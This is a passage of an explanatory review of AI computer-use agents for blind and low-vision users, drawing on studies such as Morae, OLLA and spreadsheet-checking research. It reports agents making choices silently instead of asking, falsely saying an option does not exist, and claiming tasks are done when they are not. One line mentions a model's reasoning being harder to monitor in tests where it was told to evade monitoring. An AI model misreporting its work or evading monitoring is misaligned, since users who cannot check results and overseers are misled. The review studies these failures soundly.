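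The decision function is simple, and all its inputs are the model's judgements. If the model classifies flavour as unimportant, A stays 0 and the user hears nothing, just as with the older agent. Writing the rule down does make such mistakes easier to trace, because a developer can look up which question is missing or has a wrong answer.

### The test on 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 requests from the field study, half of which involved a choice for the user. On those requests, an agent succeeded only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. On the rest, it succeeded only if it carried out every step without pausing. The researchers ran each method three times on each request.

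Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that the agent made. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Success overall | Pause precision | Pause recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a preference is unclear | 18.0 | 33.1 | 25.5 | 60.0 | 18.6 |
| Ambiguity questions at the first step only | 32.3 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 40.8 |
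| Ambiguity questions at every step | 41.1 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 57.9 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Morae | 65.6 | 44.8 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

A plain instruction achieved little, even with three examples of when to pause, as the first row shows. Asking the ambiguity questions at every step instead of only at the start raised recall from 40.8% to 57.9%. This makes sense because a tie between three waters appears only after the agent has sorted the list. But about two thirds of the agent's pauses were wrong, because constant checking led it to find too many ambiguities. Morae adds the planning stage, which nearly doubled precision by making the agent finish its critical actions first.

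Morae did much better than Operator on tasks where the user had a choice to make, but clearly worse on tasks without one, seemingly because it paused needlessly. The published rates imply that Morae paused in about 49 of the 128 tasks that needed no pause, and Operator in about 28.

Morae's small overall lead therefore depends on the mix of tasks. In the field study, annotators found unstated preferences in 182 of the 576 feasible requests (32%), although they looked for them only where the agent had wrongly reported success. Half of the test tasks needed a pause. If only 32% had, the same success rates would have put Operator ahead, by about 54% to 51%. Morae also had an advantage because its designers had used another 54 ambiguous requests from the same four people to work out when it should pause.

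On the other hand, the overall score counts a missed choice and a needless pause as equally bad. A blind user loses perhaps half a minute answering a needless pause, but she usually doesn't notice a missed choice. Morae's higher recall (69.8% against 59.1%) therefore matters more to her than that score reflects, though Morae still missed three in ten necessary pauses.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Operator from 2025, and current agents carry out web tasks far more reliably. The comparison between methods is more likely to hold for newer agents than the success rates are, because any agent that asks all its questions before opening a shop's website will miss the choices that appear only on the site.

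### Ten users and the cost of pausing

Ten other blind and low-vision people, aged 28 to 55, then used Morae, Operator and the unmodified TaxyAI for tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs. The tasks included adding the highest-rated beer to a cart, changing a calendar event and inserting page numbers into a document. The figures are averages per participant.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
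|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.50 | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Time per task, in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Awareness of results, from 1 to 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Morae took about 43 seconds longer per task than Operator, mostly because it asked people to make choices, but people also completed more tasks with it. If the times include failed attempts, the time spent per completed task differed by at most about 10% among the three agents.

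Peng and colleagues also measured how varied people's choices were, using entropy, which is zero when everybody ends up with the same option and grows as the choices spread out. Entropy was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. Variety alone proves little, because an agent that picked flavours at random would also score well. But more choices also matched people's preferences with Morae, and together the two results suggest that the other agents were steering different people towards the same products.

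All ten participants preferred Morae, but not only because of its pauses. Morae ran in the user's own browser and played sounds for clicks, typing and success, whereas Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures, which a screen reader can't read. Morae's users could also ask a second model to check the finished result, so the study can't show how much the pauses alone contributed. The study's tasks came from the 256-task test set, where half involved a choice, so people who mostly give an agent routine jobs might find Morae's questions less worthwhile.

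Even in this group, one participant was comfortable letting the agent carry on by itself. This participant thought others would want more pauses because they find it hard to monitor an agent, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to hear how confident the agent was in the options it suggested.

Peng and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a score for each step, but they have not built this. The score would combine how uncertain the situation is with how much the user cares about such decisions, and the agent would pause whenever the score exceeded a threshold. The threshold would be lower for a payment than for scrolling. The agent would learn the right level for each person from how that person uses the agent.

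Learning the threshold from behaviour is less reliable when the user is blind. A sighted user who dislikes an agent's choice can see it and object, and the agent can learn to ask next time. A blind user who never hears about the other flavours won't object, and the agent may conclude that she doesn't care. If she also sometimes skips its questions because she is busy, the agent will only have evidence for pausing less.

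An agent can avoid this by telling her about small choices without stopping. It could add the lemon water and mention in its next message that lime and peach cost the same. She could then change the flavour, and the agent could learn something about her preferences from her answer or lack of interest. This only works while the choice is still easy to change, as it is with an item in a cart. The agent has to ask before choosing the date of a non-refundable flight.

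### Offering choices by voice

Morae puts its options in a panel that people can reread, but someone who shops by voice hears them once and has to remember them. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines how to present choices to people who shop by voice. Twelve Korean adults who were blind or nearly blind each spent 50 minutes using Operator to shop on Naver, a large Korean site. A researcher typed in their spoken requests to avoid speech recognition errors.

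Participants could handle about three products at a time, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. They wanted the name, price and rating first, and other details only if they asked. They had trouble with open questions, because it is hard to say what style of jeans you want without knowing which styles the shop has. It helped when the agent offered options. All twelve asked for popular products and summaries of reviews, and they also wanted to know which colours go together and what is in fashion, which sighted shoppers can pick up by looking.

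A limit of three creates a new opportunity for silent choices, however. If eight waters share the lowest price and the agent reads out three, it has already rejected five. It should therefore say how many there are and how it picked the ones it mentions:

> Eight sparkling waters share the lowest price, 89 cents each. The three with the best ratings are lemon with 4.6 stars, lime with 4.5, and peach with 4.4. You can choose one of these or hear the other five.

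Users can't look back at speech, so participants repeatedly asked the agent to check their selection before it added anything to the cart. Shin and colleagues recommend that the agent phrase this check as a statement, such as "I'm adding the lime water, 89 cents", rather than a question. The user then only has to respond if something is wrong. But if she says nothing, the agent can't tell whether she agrees or didn't hear. That uncertainty is acceptable when adding to a cart, but a payment requires an actual answer. The study did not include payment, so it provides no evidence on how people would want to confirm one.

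Shin and colleagues note that all their participants had lost their sight after birth and that the sessions took place in a quiet, controlled setting. People blind from birth may care less about shades of grey, and keeping three products in mind would be harder on a noisy bus.

Kendrick's summer 2025 review for the American Foundation for the Blind shows why the cart needs checking. She tried a telephone service from the shopping company Innosearch that lets callers search for and order products by talking to ChatGPT. The service recognised her number and linked it to her address and payment details. When she called again a few weeks later, her cart still contained unintended items from her previous call.

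### Whether newer agents ask

Current models are much better than GPT-4o at operating software, but they still ask too few questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026 on 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone. The agents had a record of 3,051 past activities of a fictional user and could question a model that played him. For example, if he asks for his "usual restaurant" tomorrow, the record shows which restaurant he means, but the agent must ask for the time and the number of guests.

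The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. The seven models each asked for at most about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and 23% to 40% of their questions were unnecessary. Ning and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to ask. In a silent default, the agent doesn't notice the decision and accepts, say, the travel dates that the app has filled in. In a silent guess, it notices the decision and makes it for the user. One of the smaller models often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then decided against it.

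The models asked more than twice as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. So they tend to ask when something blocks them and choose without asking when they can proceed.

With a few dozen relevant past activities, the agents became much better at inferring preferences and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they became no better at recognising which details they couldn't infer from the record. One model asked for 21% of those details, down from 34% with no record. An agent that remembers past orders will probably get the shopper's favourite flavour right, but it may also be more likely to assume that she wants the usual number of bottles in a week when she has guests.

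When Claude Sonnet 5 had a separate round to ask questions before the task, it asked for 85% of the details that only the user had, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But more than half of its questions were now unnecessary. Morae's designers faced the same trade-off with a much weaker model, so it probably won't disappear just because models improve.

Training may help more. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that teaches an agent when to ask a question. In a test on written instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones, and it judged correctly whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases. An agent can detect vague wording before it starts, so the result is weaker evidence about how it would handle a tie between options that turns up halfway through a purchase.

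Agents that can't ask questions do very badly with vague requests. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a phone agent that couldn't ask questions completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous ones. Another agent, which was worse at operating the phone but could ask questions, completed 26.2% of tasks with incomplete instructions.

The other remedy is for users to say more at the start. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when a request didn't state its limits, and recommends that users specify in advance what the agent may access, what it may do and which changes need approval. This is good advice for limits such as a maximum spend of ten pounds, which the blind shopper can set without seeing the page. But she can't choose between three flavours in advance if she doesn't know that the page will offer them.

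An agent that asks the user a question also has to act on the answer correctly. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop or search on simulated websites while receiving video from a wearer's smart glasses. The wearer might ask for more of the tortillas on the kitchen counter, then change the request while the agent is working. The best of the six main models, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded in 87% of tasks. A common mistake among the weaker models was to find the right new product but leave the old one in the cart. A blind shopper, who can't see both products there, would find out only at the confirmation before payment, and only if the agent takes the items from the checkout page.

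## A three-week trial of desktop agents with blind users

People also use computers to format letters, add up columns of figures and change settings, mostly in desktop programs that blind people operate with the keyboard. In 2026 Kodandaram and colleagues gave eight blind people an agent for this kind of work to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The researchers then repeated all 1,258 of the participants' commands with four other AI models. The best of the five models completed about half of the commands.

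Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as looking in the wrong menu, which would have annoyed a sighted user too. The trial is therefore useful evidence in the dispute over whether blind people need agents designed for them or just better agents.

### OLLA and its eight users

Many existing agents give screen-reader users only limited access to their controls and action traces. OLLA is a program that connects such an agent to a blind user without changing the agent's reasoning. The user presses a keyboard shortcut in any program and gives a command in ordinary language. OLLA passes the command to the model with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and gives audio feedback after each action and when the model outputs "done". The user can also review the agent's actions with a screen reader.

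The participants were 24 to 68 years old. Two described themselves as beginners with computers and three as experts. They used OLLA in 12 programs, most often Word, Excel and PowerPoint, for tasks such as inserting a table or saving a file as a PDF. During the trial, OLLA used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Kodandaram and colleagues encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, and the average was between seven and eight. The target may have led people to use the agent for easy tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. Many commands were also variations on the same task, and the researchers reduced the 1,258 commands to 304 distinct ones.

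For the replay, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and two smaller models that anyone can download, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL. They reopened the program for each command so that one model's mistakes would not affect another's run.

### What counted as success

Four annotators did each task themselves to find the shortest sequence of steps that would complete it, then independently examined the agents' traces. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent completed the whole task, and as a partial completion if it completed at least one necessary step but didn't finish. An attempt failed if the agent made no useful progress, produced a wrong result or got stuck in an endless loop. The annotators agreed well (0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

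| Model | Success | Partial completion | Failure | Necessary steps done in partial completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5 had to work on participants' computers in whatever state it found them, while the other models started from a freshly opened program. But some participants stopped trying kinds of task that GPT-5 had repeatedly failed at, so the list of commands came to favor GPT-5. Results also varied a lot between programs, with GPT-5 succeeding at 65% of the commands in Calculator and 35% in OneNote.

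With every model, about a third of the attempts ended partway through the task. A half-finished task can be worse for a blind user than one the agent never started, even though a benchmark might give credit for it. If nothing has changed, she has only lost time, but if the agent has made two of three changes to a document, she also has to find out which two.

The success rate also doesn't measure how much the participants knew about the results. Kodandaram and colleagues don't count how often OLLA announced "done" for an unfinished task, whereas Peng and colleagues counted the false reports among the 484 completion reports in their field study.

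### Four failures that are hard to hear

One participant wanted custom margins in Word, which require filling in several fields in a dialog that opens from the Margins menu. Agents could set "narrow" margins, because that option appears as soon as the menu opens. But the agent didn't find the dialog for custom margins and reported that no matching option existed. A sighted user could open the menu and see that this was false, while a blind user who believed the report would give up on something Word can do.

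In other attempts at custom margins, the agent chose Normal or Narrow instead. This is arguably worse than saying the option doesn't exist, which at least lets the user know that her margins haven't changed.

Agents also dropped parts of requests. When told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, an agent sometimes changed only the font. When asked for a footer with a centred page number, the agent put the number on the right. A screen reader reads words the same way whatever their size or position, so the user normally has to ask it for the formatting details to discover the mistake.

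A third agent was supposed to save a Word file as a PDF. It went to the export option and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button, which was the commit point, so there was no PDF. The user might discover this only when she tried to attach the file to an email.

In Excel, an agent created a new sheet as requested but didn't recognise that it had finished. It kept pressing the new-sheet button, adding a sheet each time. OLLA's audio feedback may help, because a user who hears one action after another for such a simple request has reason to suspect a problem.

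Kodandaram and colleagues report some of these failures as shares of all unsuccessful attempts (597 for GPT-5) and others as shares of partial completions only (431), so the last column converts the GPT-5 counts to shares of all 1,258 commands.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5 | All five models | GPT-5, share of all commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't find an option behind a menu or dialog | 128 of 597 unsuccessful (21.4%) | 722 of 3,489 (20.7%) | 10.2% |
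| Chose a common default instead of what the user asked for | 68 of 597 unsuccessful (11.4%) | 227 of 3,489 (6.5%) | 5.4% |
| Dropped part of the request | 89 of 431 partial (20.6%) | 481 of 2,148 (22.4%) | 7.1% |
| Stopped too early, or carried on or repeated itself to no effect | 76 of 431 partial (17.6%) | 410 of 2,148 (19.1%) | 6.0% |

The rows overlap because the annotators recorded every kind of failure that applied to an attempt. The first row includes every case in which an agent missed a hidden option, whether or not it then denied that the option existed. There is no separate figure for such denials or for missed Save buttons.

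### What participants wanted, and what they kept back

In interviews after the three weeks, participants described uses for an agent well beyond automation. "I may not want it to do the whole task for me," one said. They wanted it to explain an unfamiliar dialog or the layout of a chart so that they could decide what to do themselves. Another participant sometimes only needed to hear "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next". A third hoped to learn how a program is organised and then manage without the agent. Participants were happier to delegate tedious or technical jobs, such as formatting documents or installing add-ons for their screen reader.

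They also wanted the agent to explain its plan and check its assumptions before it did anything hard to undo, such as deleting content. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." This kind of help would have improved the custom-margin request, because the user might have recognised the right option if the agent had read out the Margins menu.

Some participants avoided giving OLLA sensitive tasks, such as banking or anything with passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on whole types of task after bad experiences. For example, after failures with advanced formatting in Word, they didn't try similar editing in OneNote. The 52.5% therefore applies only to tasks people were willing to hand over. It may be too high for everything they would like an agent to do, because they stopped handing over some of the tasks OLLA was bad at. The trial provides no estimate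 for banking, where a mistake would do them the most harm.

### Whether agent and user share a view of the screen

OLLA's users had to take over whenever the agent got stuck, which is harder when the user and the agent perceive the program differently. In tasks that involved two programs, agents in the trial often completed only the part in one of them. For example, an agent asked to put an Excel chart into a Word report might copy the chart but never switch to Word. A sighted user would see Excel in front with the chart selected, and would paste it into Word herself. A blind user must first find out which program is active, where the focus is and whether the agent copied anything.

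Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues studied this gap with A11y-CUA, their recordings of sighted, blind and low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks. Even switching programs often reset the focus, so blind participants had to find their place again. The table compares the participants' results with those of the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

| Who did the 60 tasks | Success | Average time per task |
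|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99.2% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | about 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard | 78.33% | 325 seconds |
| Agent in the "screen reader" condition | 41.67% | 651 seconds |

The name of the last condition is misleading. A screen reader was running and the agent had no mouse, but it still saw the whole screen in its screenshots and could not use the screen reader's speech. The drop in its success rate therefore measures how much worse the model did without a mouse. We still don't know how an agent would do with only the information a blind person gets. The tasks were possible with a keyboard, since the blind participants mostly completed them, and in a third of the time.

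After a mistake, blind participants usually corrected the last step and carried on, while the agent often repeated a long sequence of keystrokes or started again. When a dialog appeared, the agent sometimes kept typing into the wrong program. Like the agents in the OLLA trial, it often did all the intermediate steps but left out the final Save or Apply. It did this both with and without the mouse. The blind participants waited for a message such as "Saved" before they considered a task finished, and often repeated an action to be sure. An agent could look for the same message and pass it on to the user.

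An agent that worked exactly as a blind user does would be easier to follow but, on this evidence, less successful. It makes more sense to let the agent work however it works best, then describe the result in terms the user can act on. For the stranded chart, it could say, "The chart is copied. Excel is in front. I haven't opened the Word report yet." Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues similarly suggest building a shared understanding of the task's state, so that blind users can take over and recover from mistakes. They see closer imitation as useful for other purposes, such as tutorials that use a person's own shortcuts. The OLLA participant who wanted to learn a program would need that kind of tutorial, because "click the icon at the top right" is little use to someone who can't see the icon.

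### The case for accessibility alignment

Hu and colleagues, who don't expect better models to be enough, argue for "accessibility alignment", which means fitting an agent's goals, behaviour and ways of communicating, and the tests developers use to judge it, to the abilities and constraints of blind and visually impaired users. They name four conditions, or stressors, that set these users' situation apart:

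- Limited verifiability: users often can't check what the agent tells them.
- High-cost errors: a misread medicine label or a wrong instruction at a crossing can injure someone.
- Cognitive burden: users have to listen to the agent while also paying attention to their surroundings.
- Privacy exposure: the agent may capture medical records, the inside of a home or other people.

The OLLA trial contains examples of at least two of the four: participants couldn't easily check formatting, and some withheld private tasks. The other two matter more on the street or when handling medicine than in Word. Hu and colleagues mostly have such settings in mind, and only 100 of the 778 tasks in their survey involve operating websites, documents or apps.

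Hu and colleagues illustrate their proposals with a system that reads a photographed medicine leaflet. Developers usually measure how much of the text such a system reads correctly. Hu and colleagues would measure whether it gets the dose and warnings right, and whether it declines to answer when the photograph is too blurred. It should then ask for another photograph or refer the user to a pharmacist. In the Word margins case, the same principle would have the agent say "I haven't found a custom-margin option", which was true, instead of "there is no such option".

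They consider two objections. One is that general-purpose agents will eventually solve the problem as they improve. They reply that an agent can do well on average across many tasks and still be unreliable for a particular group. Greater autonomy and confidence usually count as progress, but they can make matters worse for people who can't detect the remaining errors.

Hu and colleagues also respond to the objection that accessibility is a matter for interface designers, not AI developers. They argue that an agent makes decisions before anything reaches the interface, including when to act alone and how confident to be, and that screen-reader support cannot correct bad ones. The OLLA trial supports their argument. OLLA gave existing agents an accessible interface without changing how they reasoned, and the agents still dropped font sizes and missed Save buttons.

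But the same failures also support the first objection, because much of what went wrong in the trial came from the agents' lack of skill. Changing a font and its size is a basic task for any computer-use agent, and a model that did it reliably would help blind users without any special alignment.

GPT-5, the stronger model, missed fewer hidden options than the other four models did on average, but it made two other kinds of error more often. It followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit the program in 102 attempts, against an average of about 58 for the others, and it fell back on common defaults in 68 attempts, against about 40. The different starting conditions and the weaker models' tendency to fail earlier may explain some of this. Still, a blind user is more likely to overlook a plausible default than to overlook an agent's failure to make progress.

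### What newer agents change

Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-5. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of short desktop tasks. Those tasks take a person about two minutes, so they are closer to OLLA's commands than the tasks in most benchmarks are. A current model would probably complete far more than half of the 1,258 commands. Kodandaram and colleagues have published the commands, so developers can test this.

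Longer work is much harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* introduces 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to fill in an expense claim from receipts and bank records, take account of an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks. The failures were similar to those in the OLLA trial. Agents lost track of requirements, guessed instead of asking, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

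By September the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for that model, and the benchmark tracker Steel.dev lists results for two other recent systems. The partial score gives credit for each part of a task, while the last column counts only tasks the agent finished.

| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
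| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that work offline | 72.6% | not given |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking, but the trend is clear, and it supports the view that better models will solve much of the problem. The last column matters more to someone who can't check the work. Sai earned nearly three quarters of the available credit, but in more than 70% of the tasks it left something wrong or missing that its user would have to find.

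Newer models also have some of the improvements that Hu and colleagues ask for. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, although a claim about what the model can do differs from a claim that it has saved a file. Astra also asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. OpenAI developed these features for its customers in general, so some of what blind users need may arrive without separate work.

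The same goes for checking finished work, which companies also need. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* described research with a contract software maker on training models to verify that their work meets the original requirements. OpenAI was still exploring how to do this.

Developers are less likely to meet other needs by accident. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can ask a question and continue with other parts of the task. If the user doesn't answer, it makes sensible assumptions where it judges them appropriate. This suits a programmer who has stepped away. But the agent can't distinguish a user who doesn't mind from one whose screen reader never announced the question. Sighted customers will seldom complain about that, so developers have to test for it with people who use screen readers.

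More capable agents may also be harder to follow. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs rather than by clicking on the screen. Even a sighted user can't watch much of that. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. This matters to people who can't inspect the work themselves and might rely on another program to read the agent's reasoning.

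Hu and colleagues are therefore probably too pessimistic about plain mistakes, such as a wrong menu or a missed Save, which sighted customers also want fixed. They are more likely to be right about questions and reports that don't reach the user. The scores from late 2026 can't settle this second point, because none come from blind people using the agents. A better test would give blind users a current model with two ways of reporting its work, and count how many of its remaining mistakes they noticed with each.

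Such a test should include the tasks that OLLA's participants did not delegate. As agents become more reliable, people may start to trust them with their banking, where an unnoticed mistake could lose them money rather than just misplace a page number.

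## How blind spreadsheet users check AI output

The OLLA trial counted agents' mistakes, but not how often users noticed them. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) watched 12 blind people use AI for spreadsheet work. Every participant checked the results, but about half of the mistakes in charts and formatting went unnoticed.

Spreadsheets are hard to check by ear because a screen reader reads them one cell at a time. A blind teacher checking a class's marks finds an empty cell only when she reaches it. Perera explained in *Beyond Cell by Cell* (2024) that this makes blind people less productive and less independent.

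Eleven participants were totally blind and one was legally blind. Each spent about two hours on a video call doing one of two jobs. The first was to extract information, describe trends and make charts from World Bank inflation figures for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023. The second was to add formulas and formatting to a marksheet for 100 students, including conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values. Participants used their own screen readers and preferred AI tools, most often ChatGPT, followed by Copilot and Gemini.

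### The errors that went unnoticed

The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks. Some charts were missing, and others had wrong data points, a duplicate legend, or content cut off at the edge. In the marksheet, colours were missing or wrong.

Half of 15 is only seven or eight mistakes, so the share that went unnoticed is a rough figure. The tools are also more than a year old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But screen readers still give little sign of them, so a sender may miss faults that are obvious to sighted recipients. In *If We Had the Information That We Need to Interpret the World* (2026), a person with low vision explained that when a PowerPoint title doesn't fit its box, the screen reader doesn't announce that part of it is cut off. A sighted colleague in the same study found that a blind colleague's spreadsheet used "various fonts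 with no level of consistency".

Perera and colleagues found that participants checked AI output in five ways: inspecting the spreadsheet by hand, questioning the same AI again, asking a different AI, relying on what they already knew about the data, or asking a sighted person for help.

### Checking by hand

Participants used their screen readers with ordinary spreadsheet functions such as sorting, searching and filtering by colour. These functions can answer many questions exactly. For example, if the AI names the country with the highest inflation in 2022, the user can check this without relying on the AI by sorting that year's column from largest to smallest and listening to the first row.

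A blind user needs two checks to confirm that the AI coloured the right cells. If a blind teacher asked the AI to turn every mark below 50 red, she can filter the column for red cells and hear whether the remaining marks are all below 50. She also needs to filter for uncoloured cells, because the first check won't find a failing mark that the AI missed.

Reading every value in a spreadsheet is rarely practical. Eleven years of figures for 162 countries come to 1,782 values, which would take nearly an hour to hear at two seconds each. Checking an AI's instructions is also slow. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people described carrying out each step an AI suggested, listening to the screen reader's response, and often retracing their steps to make sure nothing had broken. One said, "Sometimes I end up undoing it just to be sure."

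Manual checks miss faults that don't appear in the spreadsheet's text. A blind teacher can read every number behind a chart without learning that its legend covers two of the bars. She also has to know which problem to check for. Filtering for red cells won't reveal a formula that leaves out the last student.

An agent can make these checks much shorter by stating which cells it changed and what the user should find there. For example, "Sort column K, and Sudan should come first" describes a check that a blind user can do in a few seconds. A link to the source is less useful. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about technical documents and keeps the original PDF and underlying data available for inspection, but it warns that opening these may not be a practical way for a blind reader to check an answer.

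### Asking the same AI again

Asking the AI about its own work takes less effort. Participants asked follow-up questions, requested the code or the reasoning behind a result, or started a new chat so the first answer wouldn't influence the second. This can expose a misunderstanding. If the teacher wanted the average of the final exams but the code uses the coursework column, she can find the mistake there, provided she can read code.

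Access to the AI's reasoning helped 10 of the 12 participants feel more confident in a result. But in many tools, screen readers skipped the control that opens the reasoning and went straight to the answer. Perera and colleagues recommend making that control easier to find.

Confidence is useful only if it rises more for correct results than for wrong ones. An explanation usually covers what the AI set out to do, so it can accurately describe a plan for a chart of five countries even if the finished chart shows four. A new chat removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same weaknesses.

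### Why agreement between models misled people

Nine of the 12 participants gave the output to a different AI to check, especially for visual tasks. They used image-description tools such as Be My AI, Seeing AI and Picture Smart AI, which can report that a chart is missing or has two legends. This is the only one of the five methods that lets a blind person inspect a picture without another person's help.

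Checking a chart with a second AI tool takes work, because the user has to capture the chart, move it to the other tool and phrase a suitable question. The second tool's developer may also receive the data, which is a privacy concern when the data are 100 students' marks. *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits among blind people following product manuals, who routinely combined three or more AI apps to cross-check what they heard.

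When two models agreed, participants sometimes became confident in a wrong result. Agreement is strong evidence only if the models' mistakes would have separate causes, and often they don't. Suppose a user sends two description tools a screenshot of a chart whose right-hand side is beyond the edge of the screen. Both tools may describe a chart that seems complete, and she may take their agreement as confirmation even though they worked from the same incomplete image. Models may also share a weakness, such as misreading lines that cross, or be swayed in the same way by a leading question such as "Does the chart show inflation rising after 2020?"

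Disagreement between tools is more informative than agreement because at least one answer must be wrong, but it doesn't reveal which. Blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) often compared results from different apps, but this didn't always settle whether a result was right. In one case, TapTapSee and Seeing AI, two apps that identify objects and text, gave conflicting answers.

Perera and colleagues suggest that description tools should receive the entire spreadsheet instead of a screenshot, which would remove one shared cause of error. They also propose building checks by several models into the interface. That would save users a lot of copying, but a message such as "three models agree" could add to users' false confidence unless the models work from different evidence.

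A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scanned a can's barcode first, then listened for whether the AI described the same product. The barcode database and the camera can both be wrong, but seldom for the same reason. Another participant compared several photographs of the same object, which protects against a bad angle but not against a model that misreads the label from every angle.

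### Prior knowledge and the decision to check

Some mistakes sound wrong straight away to a user who knows the subject. A teacher, for example, will question a mark of 12 for her best student. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a blind participant caught a measurement error this way, although the AI's answer included no warning. This check takes no extra work, but few people know the inflation rates of 162 countries, and even an expert will accept a wrong figure if it is plausible. Survey respondents in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) reported that AI descriptions of products were partly correct more often than completely made up. Partly correct descriptions can be harder to judge because the accurate details make the wrong ones easier to believe.

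All 12 spreadsheet users checked their results and said they never fully trusted AI. But they were doing tasks that demanded accuracy while researchers watched, so people working alone may well check less. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who regularly used generative AI. Whether they checked an answer depended on the context in which they would use it, how much was at stake, whether they had any way to check it, and how believable it sounded.

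The first two are sensible guides. A person who needs a figure for work has more reason to check it than someone who is just curious. The other two can lead people to skip the checks they most need. A blind user may not try to check a chart's layout because she has no good way to do it, and she may accept an average that sounds about right even though the formula misses one student.

An answer can also seem believable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Perera and colleagues found that participants placed more trust in tools with accessible interfaces and good reputations. One participant admitted going along with such a tool even when the data were wrong. This trust is understandable, since working well with a screen reader is a sign of careful design. But accessibility doesn't make the calculations correct, and a developer who makes an agent pleasant to use may also make users less likely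 to check for mistakes.

### How wording affects trust in a wrong description

The way an AI expresses doubt also influences whether people suspect a mistake. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), when automatic image descriptions were much cruder than they are now. They first observed six blind or visually impaired people reading social media posts with automatic captions. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, people tended to trust it anyway and invented details to explain the mismatch.

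The researchers then varied the wording in an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. When a caption emphasised the chance that it was wrong, rather than the chance that it was right, people were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch and less likely to assume it had left something out. "I'm 80% sure" and "there's a one in five chance that I'm wrong" mean the same thing, but the second is more likely to make a listener consider an error.

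Warnings like this help only if the AI gives them when it has reason for doubt. If it gave them all the time, people would soon ignore them, as they do the notice at the bottom of a chatbot's window. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on research finding that AI visual aids often answer without signalling uncertainty, even when they are guessing. Giving a confidence percentage may not help much. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) says that turning such figures into something users can act on is an open problem, and argues that a description for a blind pedestrian may need higher confidence than a label in an image search.

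For a spreadsheet, the agent can name the part it hasn't checked. An agent that had finished the marksheet could report:

> I turned 13 marks red using the rule "below 50", which covers all 100 students (cells C2 to H101). You can check a column by filtering it by colour. I also made a bar chart of the average marks, but I haven't looked at the finished chart, so labels may overlap or be cut off.

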